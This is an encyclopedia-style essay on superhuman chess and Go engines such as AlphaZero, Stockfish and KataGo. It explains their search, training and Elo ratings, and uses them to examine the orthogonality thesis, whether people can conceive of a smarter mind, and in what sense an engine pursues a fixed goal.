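# Superhuman game-playing systems as examples of agents smarter than people

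## The machines and the question they raise

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in games such as chess or Go. Engines overtook the best human chess players around the turn of the century and the best Go players in 2016 and 2017, and people no longer beat the leading engines in ordinary match play. They are the oldest and best-measured case of machines outdoing humans at something people regard as a test of intellect. Each engine has one fixed goal, which is to win the game.

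Game engines are useful in philosophy because people find it hard to imagine a mind far smarter than their own, and these engines are among the nearest things to one that they have met. A chess player can lose to an engine and go back over the moves afterwards, but it is less clear what the player learns from this. The player may now have a real conception of an agent smarter than people, or may have only the bare description "something that beats us".

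The answer bears on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named and put forward in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent could therefore be brilliant at planning and care only about, for example, counting grains of sand.

Bostrom's case relies partly on what a reader can imagine. He writes that "one can easily conceive" of an artificial intelligence whose only basic goal is to count the sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. A sceptic can grant that the goal is easy to picture but question whether the intelligence is. Most readers picture a tireless counting machine or a person with an odd obsession, and neither is much smarter than a human being. If nobody can picture the intelligence, the ease of the exercise is weak evidence that such an intelligence could have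 such a goal. Much of the thesis's immediate appeal depends on this exercise, but the thesis itself does not, because Bostrom has other arguments, including that a search for good plans can serve any goal.

### How an engine chooses a move

Chess and Go have too many possible games for a program to examine them all. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, estimate that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and games of about 80 moves, while Go has about 250 legal moves per position and games of about 150 moves. At those rates, the number of possible games has more than 120 digits for chess and about 360 for Go. A program must therefore stop looking long before the end of the game and estimate who is winning at that point, and it must leave most moves almost unexamined. Its strength depends on how accurately it estimates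 who is winning and how well it chooses which moves to examine.

AlphaZero, which the London company DeepMind built in 2017 to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is the clearest example of the procedure. Suppose it is playing White in a chess position with 31 legal moves, three of which will matter here: capturing an undefended pawn, castling, and sacrificing a knight.

The program starts from the rules, which its programmers supplied. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero's neural network has an output for each of 4,672 conceivable chess moves. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the others, which leaves 31 legal moves.

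The network takes in the board and produces two outputs. The first, from the part called the policy network, is a probability for each legal move. In the invented position, it gives the pawn capture 50%, castling 30% and the knight offer 5%, with the other 28 moves sharing the remaining 15%. The second output is the value estimate, a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). When the network evaluates the position after each candidate move, its estimates for White are +0.11 for the capture, +0.13 for castling and −0.05 for the knight offer, after which White stands to lose a piece.

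So far the program has not looked ahead beyond the move itself. It would take the pawn if it stopped at the policy network, but castle if it went by the first value estimates.

Next comes the tree search, a series of simulations (800 per move during AlphaZero's training). Each simulation walks down a line of moves for both sides until it reaches a position that the program has not yet evaluated, runs the network there, and adds the new value to the running average of every move along the way. At Black's turns the sign flips, so that the search looks for Black's good replies as well as White's. What steers the walk is a sum, Q + U. Q is the average value of a move so far. U is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has neglected. In the AlphaGo paper Silver and colleagues give it this form:

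U = c × P × √(visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

P is the policy network's probability for the move, and c is a constant, set to 1 in this example. This gives the following figures.

| | Capture the pawn | Castle | Offer the knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy probability | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| First value estimate | +0.11 | +0.13 | −0.05 |
| Visits after 100 simulations | 55 | 41 | 1 |
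| Average value then (Q) | +0.10 | +0.12 | −0.05 |
| Q + U for the next simulation | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Visits after 800 simulations | 55 | 41 | 696 |
| Average value then (Q) | +0.10 | +0.12 | +0.40 |

After 100 simulations (three of them went to other moves), the knight offer still has a poor average. But its bonus has grown because the search has visited it only once, and the sum of its average and bonus is now narrowly the highest. The 101st simulation goes there and gets one move further, to the position after Black takes the knight. Black's king is now exposed, and the network returns +0.51. This raises the knight offer's average from −0.05 to +0.23, so nearly all of the remaining 700 simulations go there too.

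Finally, in a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, which here is the knight offer. This is safer than playing the move with the best average, because a high average over two or three visits may be a fluke. A move gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high as the visits accumulate.

Something similar happened in an informal game between AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, and Fan Hui, the European champion. Silver and colleagues print the policy probabilities, values and visit counts behind one of AlphaGo's moves, along with the line of play the search had visited most. Fan Hui did not play the reply in that line, but in his commentary after the game he said he preferred it to his own.

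Anyone with a pocket calculator can check the table above, but that isn't enough to play like AlphaZero. Numbers such as the 5% and the +0.51 come from a network whose weights nobody wrote by hand, and a real search repeats the arithmetic over thousands of positions for a single move. People can therefore have a complete description of how the machine chooses a move and still have very little idea which one it will play.

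### From hand-written rules to self-play

Engines differ in where they get the knowledge they use to evaluate positions. An engine that only applies human chess knowledge faster is a different kind of example from one that acquired its knowledge on its own.

In May 1997, IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. To evaluate a position, it added up weighted features that experts had listed by hand, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Its alpha-beta search assumed the best reply at every turn and dropped a line as soon as it was provably worse than one already found. Chess engines kept to this design for the next two decades.

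This approach failed in Go because there was no good way to evaluate positions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, attributes this to the game's subtlety, which kept scientists from finding rules of thumb that worked. AlphaGo got around the problem by learning from human games first. Silver and colleagues trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of it through self-play, in which it trained on games against versions of itself, and the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. They trained a separate value network to predict the winner, using 30 million positions from self-play games. The human-trained policy network was weaker than the self-play one but worked better inside the search. The researchers guessed that this was because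 humans pick a more varied set of promising moves, while self-play had narrowed the other network towards a single best move.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. More than 200 million people watched that match, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. Professional commentators at first took AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game for a mistake, as Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond*. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals around the start of 2017. In May of that year, AlphaGo won all three games against the world number one, 19-year-old Ke Jie, in Wuzhen, as Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported. Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that this would be its last match event.

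DeepMind then took the human games away. AlphaGo Zero, the subject of Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, began from random play and knew only the rules. Its training is a loop. The program plays itself, using the tree search to choose each move. The search's visit counts are usually a better guide to the position than the policy network's first probabilities, so training pulls the network towards them, and it pulls the value estimate towards the game's actual result. The quantity that training reduces is

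(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v the value estimate, π the search's probabilities and p the policy network's. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large. The better network makes for a better search, which supplies better targets for the next round.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and won them all. For comparison, Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting human experts' moves, but much worse at Go. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy different in kind from the human one.

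AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi with almost no changes. *Learning to Play* calls it the first program to show that one design can be both general and strong. Only the design is general, since Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that plays chess cannot play Go. The chess copy surpassed Stockfish 8, a version of the leading conventional engine, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. Over 100 games in 2017, the finished program won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while evaluating about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Stockfish had a gigabyte of memory for its search table, which is little for 64 processor threads, so the score may overstate AlphaZero's advantage somewhat, but the memory limit is very unlikely to explain the whole margin.

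DeepMind never released AlphaZero. Volunteers rebuilt the method as Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, and David Wu's KataGo, released in 2019, applied much the same method to Go, with refinements. Leela soon caught up with the conventional engines. In 2020 it beat Stockfish in a 200-game final with only 26 decisive games, as Chess.com reported in *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*.

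Stockfish's developers responded by changing its design. In August 2020 they added a small neural network, an idea from computer shogi, to evaluate positions, and they credited it for most of the jump in strength of Stockfish 12. They removed the hand-written evaluation entirely in version 16.1, in 2024. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search and has no policy network, so the steps above describe it only in part. Hand-tuned rules of thumb decide which moves it examines first and how deeply, and the network supplies the value. That network learned from hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network, according to the Stockfish 19 release notes. Stockfish is the most conventional of the leading engines, but its evaluation now comes indirectly from self-play.

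### Elo ratings and the engines of 2026

Match scores are hard to compare across opponents, so players and programmers use the Elo rating, a number for playing strength. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If player A has rating R(A) and player B has rating R(B), A's expected score per game is

E(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) ÷ 400))

with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76 and a lead of 400 about 0.91. The formula also runs backwards, from scores to ratings. AlphaZero's 28 wins and 72 draws make 64 points out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo over Stockfish 8 under those conditions. A score of 100–0, like AlphaGo Zero's, corresponds to no finite lead at all. It shows that the gap is large and leaves open how large.

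Researchers can also use ratings to measure the parts of an engine separately. Silver and colleagues rated a longer-trained AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, and the same network without search, playing its most probable move, at 3,055. The network alone was therefore close to the level of the AlphaGo version that beat the professional Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144, and search added more than 2,100 points. By the rating formula, the network alone should score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program.

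Stockfish is the leading chess engine in 2026. Chessdom reports that it won the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship's 29th season, played between January and April, by 59–41 over a newcomer called Reckless, a lead of about 63 Elo points. It was Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row. Leela Chess Zero, its usual opponent, missed the final. The match had 64 decisive games, mainly because the organisers make the engines start from risky openings. From ordinary openings, nearly every game would end in a draw. In Go, most strong players use KataGo to study their games.

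Chess engines are still improving against one another. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 Elo points over its predecessor, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more. Stockfish's developers say version 18 is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware. On the best machines, it searches more than 500 million positions a second.

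## What it takes to conceive of a smarter mind

A chess player can know that Stockfish would beat the world champion without being able to imagine what makes it so much better. Whether that player has conceived of a smarter agent depends on what "conceive" means, and philosophers use the word in two quite different senses.

### Positive and negative conceivability

The philosopher of mind David Chalmers distinguished negative from positive conceivability in 2002, while asking whether what people can conceive is a guide to what is possible. He restates his definitions in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*. A statement is negatively conceivable if one cannot rule it out by reasoning alone, which usually means one finds no contradiction in it. It is positively conceivable if one can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true.

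"There is a flying pig" is conceivable in both ways, but some mathematical statements are conceivable only negatively. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, mathematicians could find no contradiction in the idea that it was false, but nobody could imagine a situation in which it was false. They could imagine a newspaper announcing a counterexample, but that would only be evidence, because a newspaper can be wrong. Chalmers requires the imagined situation to "verify" the statement, meaning that anyone who thinks the situation through will see that the statement is true in it.

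Many pictures of superior intelligence fail this requirement. Someone who imagines a genius filling a blackboard while professors gasp has imagined evidence of brilliance without determining whether the writing on the board is any good.

Chalmers also distinguishes what is conceivable at first glance from what is ideally conceivable, which remains conceivable however well one reasons about it. It was conceivable at first glance that Fermat's theorem was false, but this was never ideally conceivable. Positive conceptions less often turn out to be incoherent, but some do. In a puzzle by José Benardete, one grim reaper will kill a man at 1 pm if he is still alive, another at 12:30, another at 12:15, and so on without end. The man is alive at noon. He cannot survive to any later moment, because some reaper would kill him before then. But no reaper can kill him either, because an earlier one should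 already have done so. Each reaper is easy to imagine, and the contradiction appears only when one puts them all together. Bostrom's sand-counter also combines things that people usually imagine separately, an enormous intelligence and a trivial goal, so being able to imagine each of them is not quite enough to show that the combination is coherent.

Chalmers treats a positive conception that has survived some hard thought as much stronger evidence that something is possible than a first-glance negative conception, which he considers weak evidence. A sceptic about the sand-counter can therefore admit that the description contains no obvious contradiction and still say that Bostrom's readers have not conceived of anything that should persuade them.

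A person can have a positive conception of something without picturing it. René Descartes, in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), observed that he understood a chiliagon, which has a thousand sides, just as well as he understood a triangle, although he could not picture its sides. He added that any blurred shape that came to mind would be no different from the one he would imagine for a myriagon, which has ten thousand sides, and would not help him work out what sets a chiliagon apart. Someone who knows the formula for the angles of a polygon can tell the two apart without picturing either, by calculating that each corner measures 179.64 degrees in a regular chiliagon and 179.964 degrees in a regular myriagon.

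A positive conception is harder to define when it doesn't include a mental picture. According to Trogdon's *What is non-perceptual positive conceivability?*, Chalmers's answer is that a person represents a particular situation and judges that it verifies the statement. Chalmers admits that his account is not a strict definition. But Descartes's example suggests a test: whether the conception lets a person draw conclusions about the thing and distinguish it from similar things. "Something that beats us" does badly on this test because it fits Deep Blue, AlphaZero and Stockfish 19 equally well, and nobody could work out from it how they differ.

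### The story Vinge could not write

Science-fiction writers have had to imagine smarter minds because they have to give their characters thoughts. Ted Chiang, in an essay excerpted by (Roughly) Daily, argues that people couldn't imagine a more-than-human intelligence without making it supernatural until after Darwin, when they came to see humanity as a point on a line that might continue. J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), usually counted as the first novel on the subject, followed half a century later. Knowing that intelligence might extend beyond ours doesn't help a writer work out what a smarter character would think.

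Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, ran into this problem in 1962, when he was in his last year of high school and wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he first wrote a story in which scientists try the link on a chimpanzee, and that John W. Campbell, who edited the magazine *Analog*, bought it. Vinge never wrote the "important" story, about the human. When he once tried something similar, Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

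The difficulty already shows in the chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!". Norman, the chimpanzee, has the US government's entire files in his memory. In under six hours he escapes from the most secure post in the country and works out that the Soviets have a spy network the authorities had missed. Vinge can show the memory by printing what Norman looks up. For the deduction, he writes that many details "seemed to crystallize into an idea" and that Norman knew the answer "without any specific reason", so readers have to take the reasoning on trust.

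Vinge advised other writers to keep their superhumans offstage, or to show them as children, in disguise or senile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, turned this advice into a rule he calls Vinge's law, which says that a character cannot be much smarter than the author, because the author would have to be that smart to know how the character would think. The entry *Vinge law* lists some limited ways around it. An author can plant helpful objects in earlier chapters, choose only puzzles that the character can solve, or declare that a promising plan works. The entry also cites the novelist Larry Niven, who noted that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months.

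Niven's trick makes the character faster, but Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought speed was the less important difference. He called a human-level mind running at high speed "weakly" superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in more than speed, though he found it hard to say how. He gave the example of a dog's mind, which could run very fast for a thousand years and perhaps never produce a single human insight.

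The writer's difficulty can be turned into an argument that no one can form a positive conception of a mind smarter than their own. A mind is smarter because its thoughts are better, so a person must imagine those thoughts to see that an imagined mind is smarter. But imagining a thought in full means thinking it, just as anyone who imagines every step of a proof has gone through the proof. A person who imagined the thoughts in full would therefore be as smart as the imagined mind, and a person who didn't would have left out whatever made it smarter.

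Someone who imagines a flying pig can reasonably ignore its bones, because they are beside the point and a biologist could presumably supply them. But when someone imagines a smarter mind, the missing detail is the intelligence itself, so they can't excuse the gap by saying that thought experiments always leave things out.

Vinge sometimes went further, saying in *Vernor Vinge*, an interview in Lightspeed, that one could bring Mark Twain into the twenty-first century and explain it to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. If people are like the goldfish, they could not follow a smarter mind's thoughts even if it explained them. A friend of Vinge's in robotics replied that the future would be intelligible to anyone whose own intelligence grew along with it. This reply does not apply to people whose intelligence stays the same.

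### Conceiving of a thinker without thinking its thoughts

The argument's weak point is the claim that one must imagine a mind's thoughts to see that it is smarter. A student who has failed for a week to prove a theorem can easily imagine a better mathematician proving it in an afternoon, without imagining the proof itself. The student only needs to know what a proof is and what makes one correct. If the mathematician handed over the proof, the student could check it line by line, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

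James Wallace Harris makes a related reply to Campbell in *If we can't imagine human superintelligence can we describe it in fiction* (2025), on the blog Classics of Science Fiction. People cannot imagine being a dog, he writes, but they can study a dog's senses and work out what it perceives. A novelist could likewise describe a superior mind from outside, by what it notices and what it does as a result. His most convincing example is *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation turns a janitor with an intellectual disability into a genius, but Harris says the man only reaches the top of the present human range. The student's better mathematician is human too, and writes proofs that other humans can check. Both examples show that people can conceive of a mind better than their own, but not that they can conceive of one better than every human mind.

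Yudkowsky tried to help readers imagine a smarter mind by combining many minds of a familiar kind. His short story *That Alien Message* begins in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars start to change in brightness, and people try to work out why. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains that he needed thousands of Einsteins thinking for decades because, if he had described a single superintelligence in a box looking at a webcam, readers would have asked how it could possibly make sense of what it saw.

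Imagining many human thinkers working very fast is probably the best way anyone has to build a positive conception of a smarter mind out of ordinary materials, since a reader can imagine every part of it. Vinge would object that this produces only a great many human thoughts very quickly, and so only a weakly superhuman mind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed, would ever reach a human insight. The objection is less damaging than that example suggests, because a thousand physicists working for decades do arrive at ideas that none of them had at the start. But the method fits the game engines only partly, because imagining an ordinary player with a great deal of extra time leaves out much of what makes an engine strong. AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 while evaluating far fewer positions, so its advantage did not come from speed, and AlphaGo Zero's network was already strong without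 any search.

### Three grades of grasp

The student's case depends on being able to check the proof. It shows that there is a stage between knowing that somebody is better and being as good oneself. For game engines, it helps to distinguish three grades of grasp:

- **Knowing** that the agent will win. A beginner can have this from a table of results.
- **Following** why its move is good once shown. A club player who would never have offered the knight in the earlier example might see, after Black takes it, that Black's king has lost its cover.
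- **Finding** such moves oneself. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves, as Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out.

People who can know only that the engine will win are unsure of its moves but fairly sure of the result. Arbital's entry takes its title from this state.

The argument from Vinge's difficulty is too strict because it assumes that someone can have a positive conception of a smarter mind only if they can find what that mind would find. By that standard, a club player could not conceive of a grandmaster, and a student could not conceive of a better mathematician. The standard would also make the question trivial, since a player who can find all of a stronger player's moves is by definition no weaker.

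Someone who imagines a machine beating the best chess players game after game has imagined a machine that plays better than people, because playing chess better just means scoring better. But those wins do not establish that the machine is smarter. A machine that looked up each move in an impossibly large table of answers would win just as often, and most people would hesitate to call it smart. Someone who knows only the results cannot tell this machine from AlphaZero, much as Descartes could not tell his blurred mental image of a chiliagon, which has a thousand sides, from one of a myriagon, which has ten thousand.

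That leaves being able to follow a smarter player's move once shown it as the most plausible requirement. A player who follows the knight offer sees what it achieves and why a weaker player would reject it, so their conception of the engine now includes some of what makes it better. But seeing a solution isn't always enough to follow it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand running cold river water over a surface, but the sketch would not look like a solution to them because they lack the physics that explains why it works. An explanation might supply the physics, so "once shown" could mean anything from seeing the next few moves to months of teaching, and the requirement needs to specify which.

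A person can also be wrong about having followed a move. After a game, a commentator can find a reason for almost any winning move, and the reason may have little to do with why the move won. A better sign of understanding is being able to use the idea in a new position. But someone who can do that can already find a few such moves, so the line between following and finding is not sharp. What is conceivable at first glance also varies from person to person, and a grandmaster may have a positive conception of an engine where a beginner has none.

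### The argument from game engines

The case for engines as examples of a smarter agent rests on four premises:

1. The engine is an agent with a fixed goal.
2. It is smarter than any human in pursuing that goal.
3. People positively grasp it as such.
4. What they grasp carries over to general agents.

If all four hold, people have a positive conception of a general agent that is smarter than they are and has a fixed goal, and the sceptic's complaint about the sand-counter is much weaker. Machines that outplay people at chess already exist, so nobody has to imagine them to show that they are possible. People need imagination to get from those machines to agents that do not exist.

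To count as an agent with a fixed goal, the engine has to pursue winning in some sense beyond producing moves that happen to win. The defender needs to explain what pursuing a goal is and whether a thermostat does it too, since it also acts to bring about a certain result. The goal also has to stay the same as the engine gets stronger.

To call the engine smarter, we need a meaning of "smarter" that applies within a single game. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes in his 1993 essay, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, and no chess engine comes close to that. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) adopts Good's definition and considers the possibility that for every narrow activity that machines dominate, such as chess, there is another that humans dominate. But scoring higher than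 people at a task cannot be enough to make a machine smarter, because a pocket calculator outdoes everyone at long division.

"Smarter" can also refer to either instrumental or general intelligence. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) discusses an argument by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon that depends on this distinction. Instrumental intelligence is skill at reaching whatever goal one has. General intelligence covers nearly every domain of interest. Müller and Cannon point out that ethics is one of these domains, so an agent with enough general intelligence might see that its goal was bad and change it. A game-playing engine can be smarter than people only in the instrumental sense, so the premise has to specify that sense.

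The claim about positive grasp requires people to follow at least a fair sample of the engine's moves without deceiving themselves. The words "as such" also require them to grasp the engine as a smarter agent. A grandmaster who admires one knight sacrifice has understood that move, but to meet this second requirement must also see how moves like it serve the aim of winning and why people tend to miss them.

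Finally, this understanding carries over to general agents only if it does not depend on features specific to board games, such as a short list of rules and an undisputed winner. Yudkowsky notes that a novice who cannot predict a chess program's moves still knows that it will not reach out and knock over the board.

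## In what sense an engine pursues a fixed goal

The argument from game engines starts from the premise that an engine is an agent with a fixed goal. AlphaZero's goal is easy to find because its programmers wrote it down. When a training game ends, the program applies the rules to the final position and scores it +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The score does not depend on capturing pieces, playing attractively or winning early. AlphaZero's network learns to rate positions with an extra queen highly only because such positions usually lead to wins.

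This scoring stayed the same through all 700,000 steps of AlphaZero's training, while its play went from random to superhuman. The network couldn't change the scoring, because training adjusts the network's weights and the score comes from the rules of the game. So the goal is fixed in a straightforward sense, but only because engineers designed the system that way. A system that could change its own goal might behave differently.

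The score also matters during play. Silver and colleagues explain that the rules determine the value of a simulation that reaches the end of the game. For most of a game the end is too far off for the search to reach, so AlphaZero relies mainly on the network's value estimate, a forecast of the final score.

### Winning by half a point

AlphaGo won its first game against Ke Jie in 2017 by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Demis Hassabis told reporters afterwards that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning and ignores the size of the win, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017). The narrow margin is therefore weaker evidence of a close game than it would be between two people.

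Suppose AlphaGo has two moves to choose from late in a game. An invasion wins by 20.5 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 10.5. A quiet move wins by half a point 98% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. The invasion's average margin is 17.4 points, against 0.48 for the quiet move. But AlphaGo scores every win the same, whatever the margin, so it plays the quiet move because it is more likely to win.

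Caution only partly explains why AlphaGo gives up points when it is winning. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) notes that AlphaGo plays inferior moves in final positions because it treats all winning final positions as equivalent. Once every reasonable move wins, its goal doesn't favor keeping points, even when keeping them carries no risk.

Pasqualini and colleagues also trained an engine to maximise its margin. They took Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, moved it to a small 9×9 board and replaced the win-or-loss result with the difference in points. The engine played 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, and lost 14, including several in which it had been clearly ahead. In balanced positions it often tried to extend its lead when a narrow win was available, and lost as a result. It scored 48% against a win-trained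 engine rated about 3,000 and 15.5% against one rated about 3,500. This was a single training run on a small board, so it is weak evidence that training for margin works less well than training for wins. But we would expect an engine trained to maximise its margin to overreach in this way.

KataGo's goal lies between the two. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), its search maximises a sum of two terms:

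u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) ÷ b)

Here x is the final margin in points, b is the width of the board, x₀ sets the margin at which the second term is zero, and c sets how much the margin matters. KataGo's main training run began with c at 0.5. With that value, a full-sized board and x₀ at zero, a half-point win is worth about 1.01, a 20-point win 1.26 and a 40-point win 1.36. A half-point loss is worth about −1.01, so the difference between winning and losing matters more than any difference in margin. The second term makes KataGo more useful for handicap games and analysing human games.

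### Reversing the goal

One way to separate an engine's goal from its skill is to reverse the goal and leave everything else unchanged. In an invented position, White has three moves, Black has two replies to each, and the game then ends. The results are from White's point of view.

| White's move | Result after Black's first reply | Result after Black's second reply | Value of the move | Value with the signs reversed |
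|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The search assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each move is worth the lower of its two results. White plays A, which guarantees at least a draw.

If we reverse the sign of every final result, a loss counts as +1 and a win as −1. Move A's results become −1 and 0, so it is worth −1. B's become −1 and +1, so it is also worth −1. C's become 0 and +1, so it is worth 0, and White plays C. The program examines the same positions and does the same arithmetic as before, but it now plays the move after which White cannot win.

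The search still assumes that Black opposes White, so it now assumes that Black is trying to lose too, which makes losing difficult. After move B, White loses only if Black chooses to win. Chess problems in which one side forces an unwilling opponent to give checkmate are called selfmates. The forum thread *A Stockfish that tries to lose every game of chess* describes one way to force this, by giving a check that the opponent can block only by delivering checkmate. Losing this way takes considerable skill at chess.

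A cruder method is to rate the moves normally and play the lowest-rated one. WorstFish, a bot on the website Lichess, appears to do this with ratings from Stockfish 14, and visitors try to lose to it. In one game it opened by pushing two pawns near its king, which let its opponent give checkmate on the second move. The opponent, presumably trying to lose, played something else but gave checkmate later anyway. In the invented position, this method cannot choose between B and C, since both are worth −1 to a player who wants to win. The reversed search can, because it allows for an opponent who doesn't want to win either.

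AlphaZero would be harder to reverse. Its value estimate predicts the result of a game between two players who are trying to win, and changing the sign does not make it predict the result when both are trying to lose. An extra queen helps a player win, for example, but it may also help a player force a selfmate. To get an expert loser, one would have to reverse the final scores and retrain the network from scratch.

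### AlphaZero under altered rules

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues at DeepMind trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine altered versions of chess, using the same settings each time. Eight of the versions changed which moves are legal. For example, one banned castling, another let pawns move sideways, and another let players capture their own pieces. The ninth kept the moves the same but changed the goal by making stalemate a win for the player who forces it, as in shatranj, an ancestor of chess.

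The engine trained on the ninth version did pursue stalemate, winning 37.2% of its decisive games that way. This figure overstates the effect of the new rule, because the engine often gave stalemate when it could have given checkmate. Both endings score +1, so it had no reason to prefer checkmate.

AlphaZero's score also left out other things that people care about. A slow win scored as much as a quick one, so it didn't try to win quickly. In the version of chess with self-capture, it occasionally captured its own queen in a winning position, for no purpose. Few people would do this, but losing the queen didn't lower AlphaZero's score if the win was safe.

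Tomašev and colleagues had no other strong players of the new games to test these engines against. They relied partly on the judgement of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, and assumed that the engines were about equally strong. With that reservation, the study shows that one learning procedure can produce skilled players of ten games, including ordinary chess. However, all ten goals are to win a game very like chess, and the orthogonality thesis covers a far wider range of goals.

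### Dennett's chess computer and the tablebase

An engine's programmers can change its goal by changing a number, but one might doubt that a program that calculates with a number is pursuing anything. In "Intentional Systems" (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to argue that it can be useful to describe such a machine either as calculating or as pursuing a goal.

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what the computer will do. From the physical stance, one works from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics, which is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one works from its program and assumes that the program runs as intended. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and works out the most rational move. The intentional stance usually works best against a good program. Dennett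 calls anything that people can reliably predict and explain this way an intentional system, whether or not it has real beliefs and desires inside it.

The method works less well against modern engines, because an opponent who cannot find the best move cannot predict it. But it still rules out many moves. Someone who assumes that Stockfish wants to win will correctly expect it to take an undefended queen and to avoid a threatened checkmate.

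The intentional stance also helps distinguish Stockfish from a thermostat. One can say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but the rule "turn the heating on below 20" predicts its behaviour just as well. Nobody has a comparably short rule that predicts Stockfish's moves without mentioning winning. Ascribing a goal is therefore more useful for predicting what Stockfish will do than for predicting what the thermostat will do.

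It is harder to say in what sense an endgame tablebase pursues a goal. A tablebase stores the best move for every chess position with at most six pieces, or seven in some tables. To build one, a program starts from all the checkmates and works backwards. It marks a position as won if some legal move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every legal move leads to a position won for the opponent. When the program can add no more wins or losses, the remaining positions are draws. After that, a program can play perfectly by looking up each position.

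The assumption that a player wants to win predicts a tablebase's results even better than Stockfish's, because a tablebase never makes a mistake. If successful prediction is all that matters, a tablebase is an ideal example of a chess player with a goal. But it doesn't compare alternatives or look at future positions during a game. Both systems' moves can also be predicted without assuming a goal, by looking them up in a copy of the table or running a copy of Stockfish, so this doesn't distinguish the two.

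A tablebase and a search respond differently when the goal changes. If stalemate became a win, a tablebase would keep giving moves based on the old rule until somebody recomputed it. A search that reaches the end of the game would adjust as soon as a programmer changed the value of stalemate. AlphaZero would fall between the two. Its search would use the new value wherever it reached a stalemate, but its value estimates would be out of date until it had trained again. A search therefore uses the value of winning every time it chooses a move, whereas a tablebase's moves were fixed when the table was built. Dennett could accept this distinction by requiring that the intentional stance predict behaviour under altered rules as well as ordinary ones.

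Researchers who try to measure goals from behaviour face a related problem, because the same behaviour can fit several goals. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it optimises for that goal predicts its behaviour. By this definition, a mouse that always heads for the cheese in a maze has the goal of getting the cheese. But the mouse may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour may fit all three. Likewise, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement only shows how well a chosen model fits the system.

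That conclusion seems too strong for game engines, where people can inspect the score and run experiments. AlphaGo's half-point wins are evidence against a preference for large margins, and AlphaZero's pointless self-captures are evidence against a preference for speed. But people can't tell from an ordinary game whether an engine aims to win by legal moves or by any means available, because legal moves are the only means it has.

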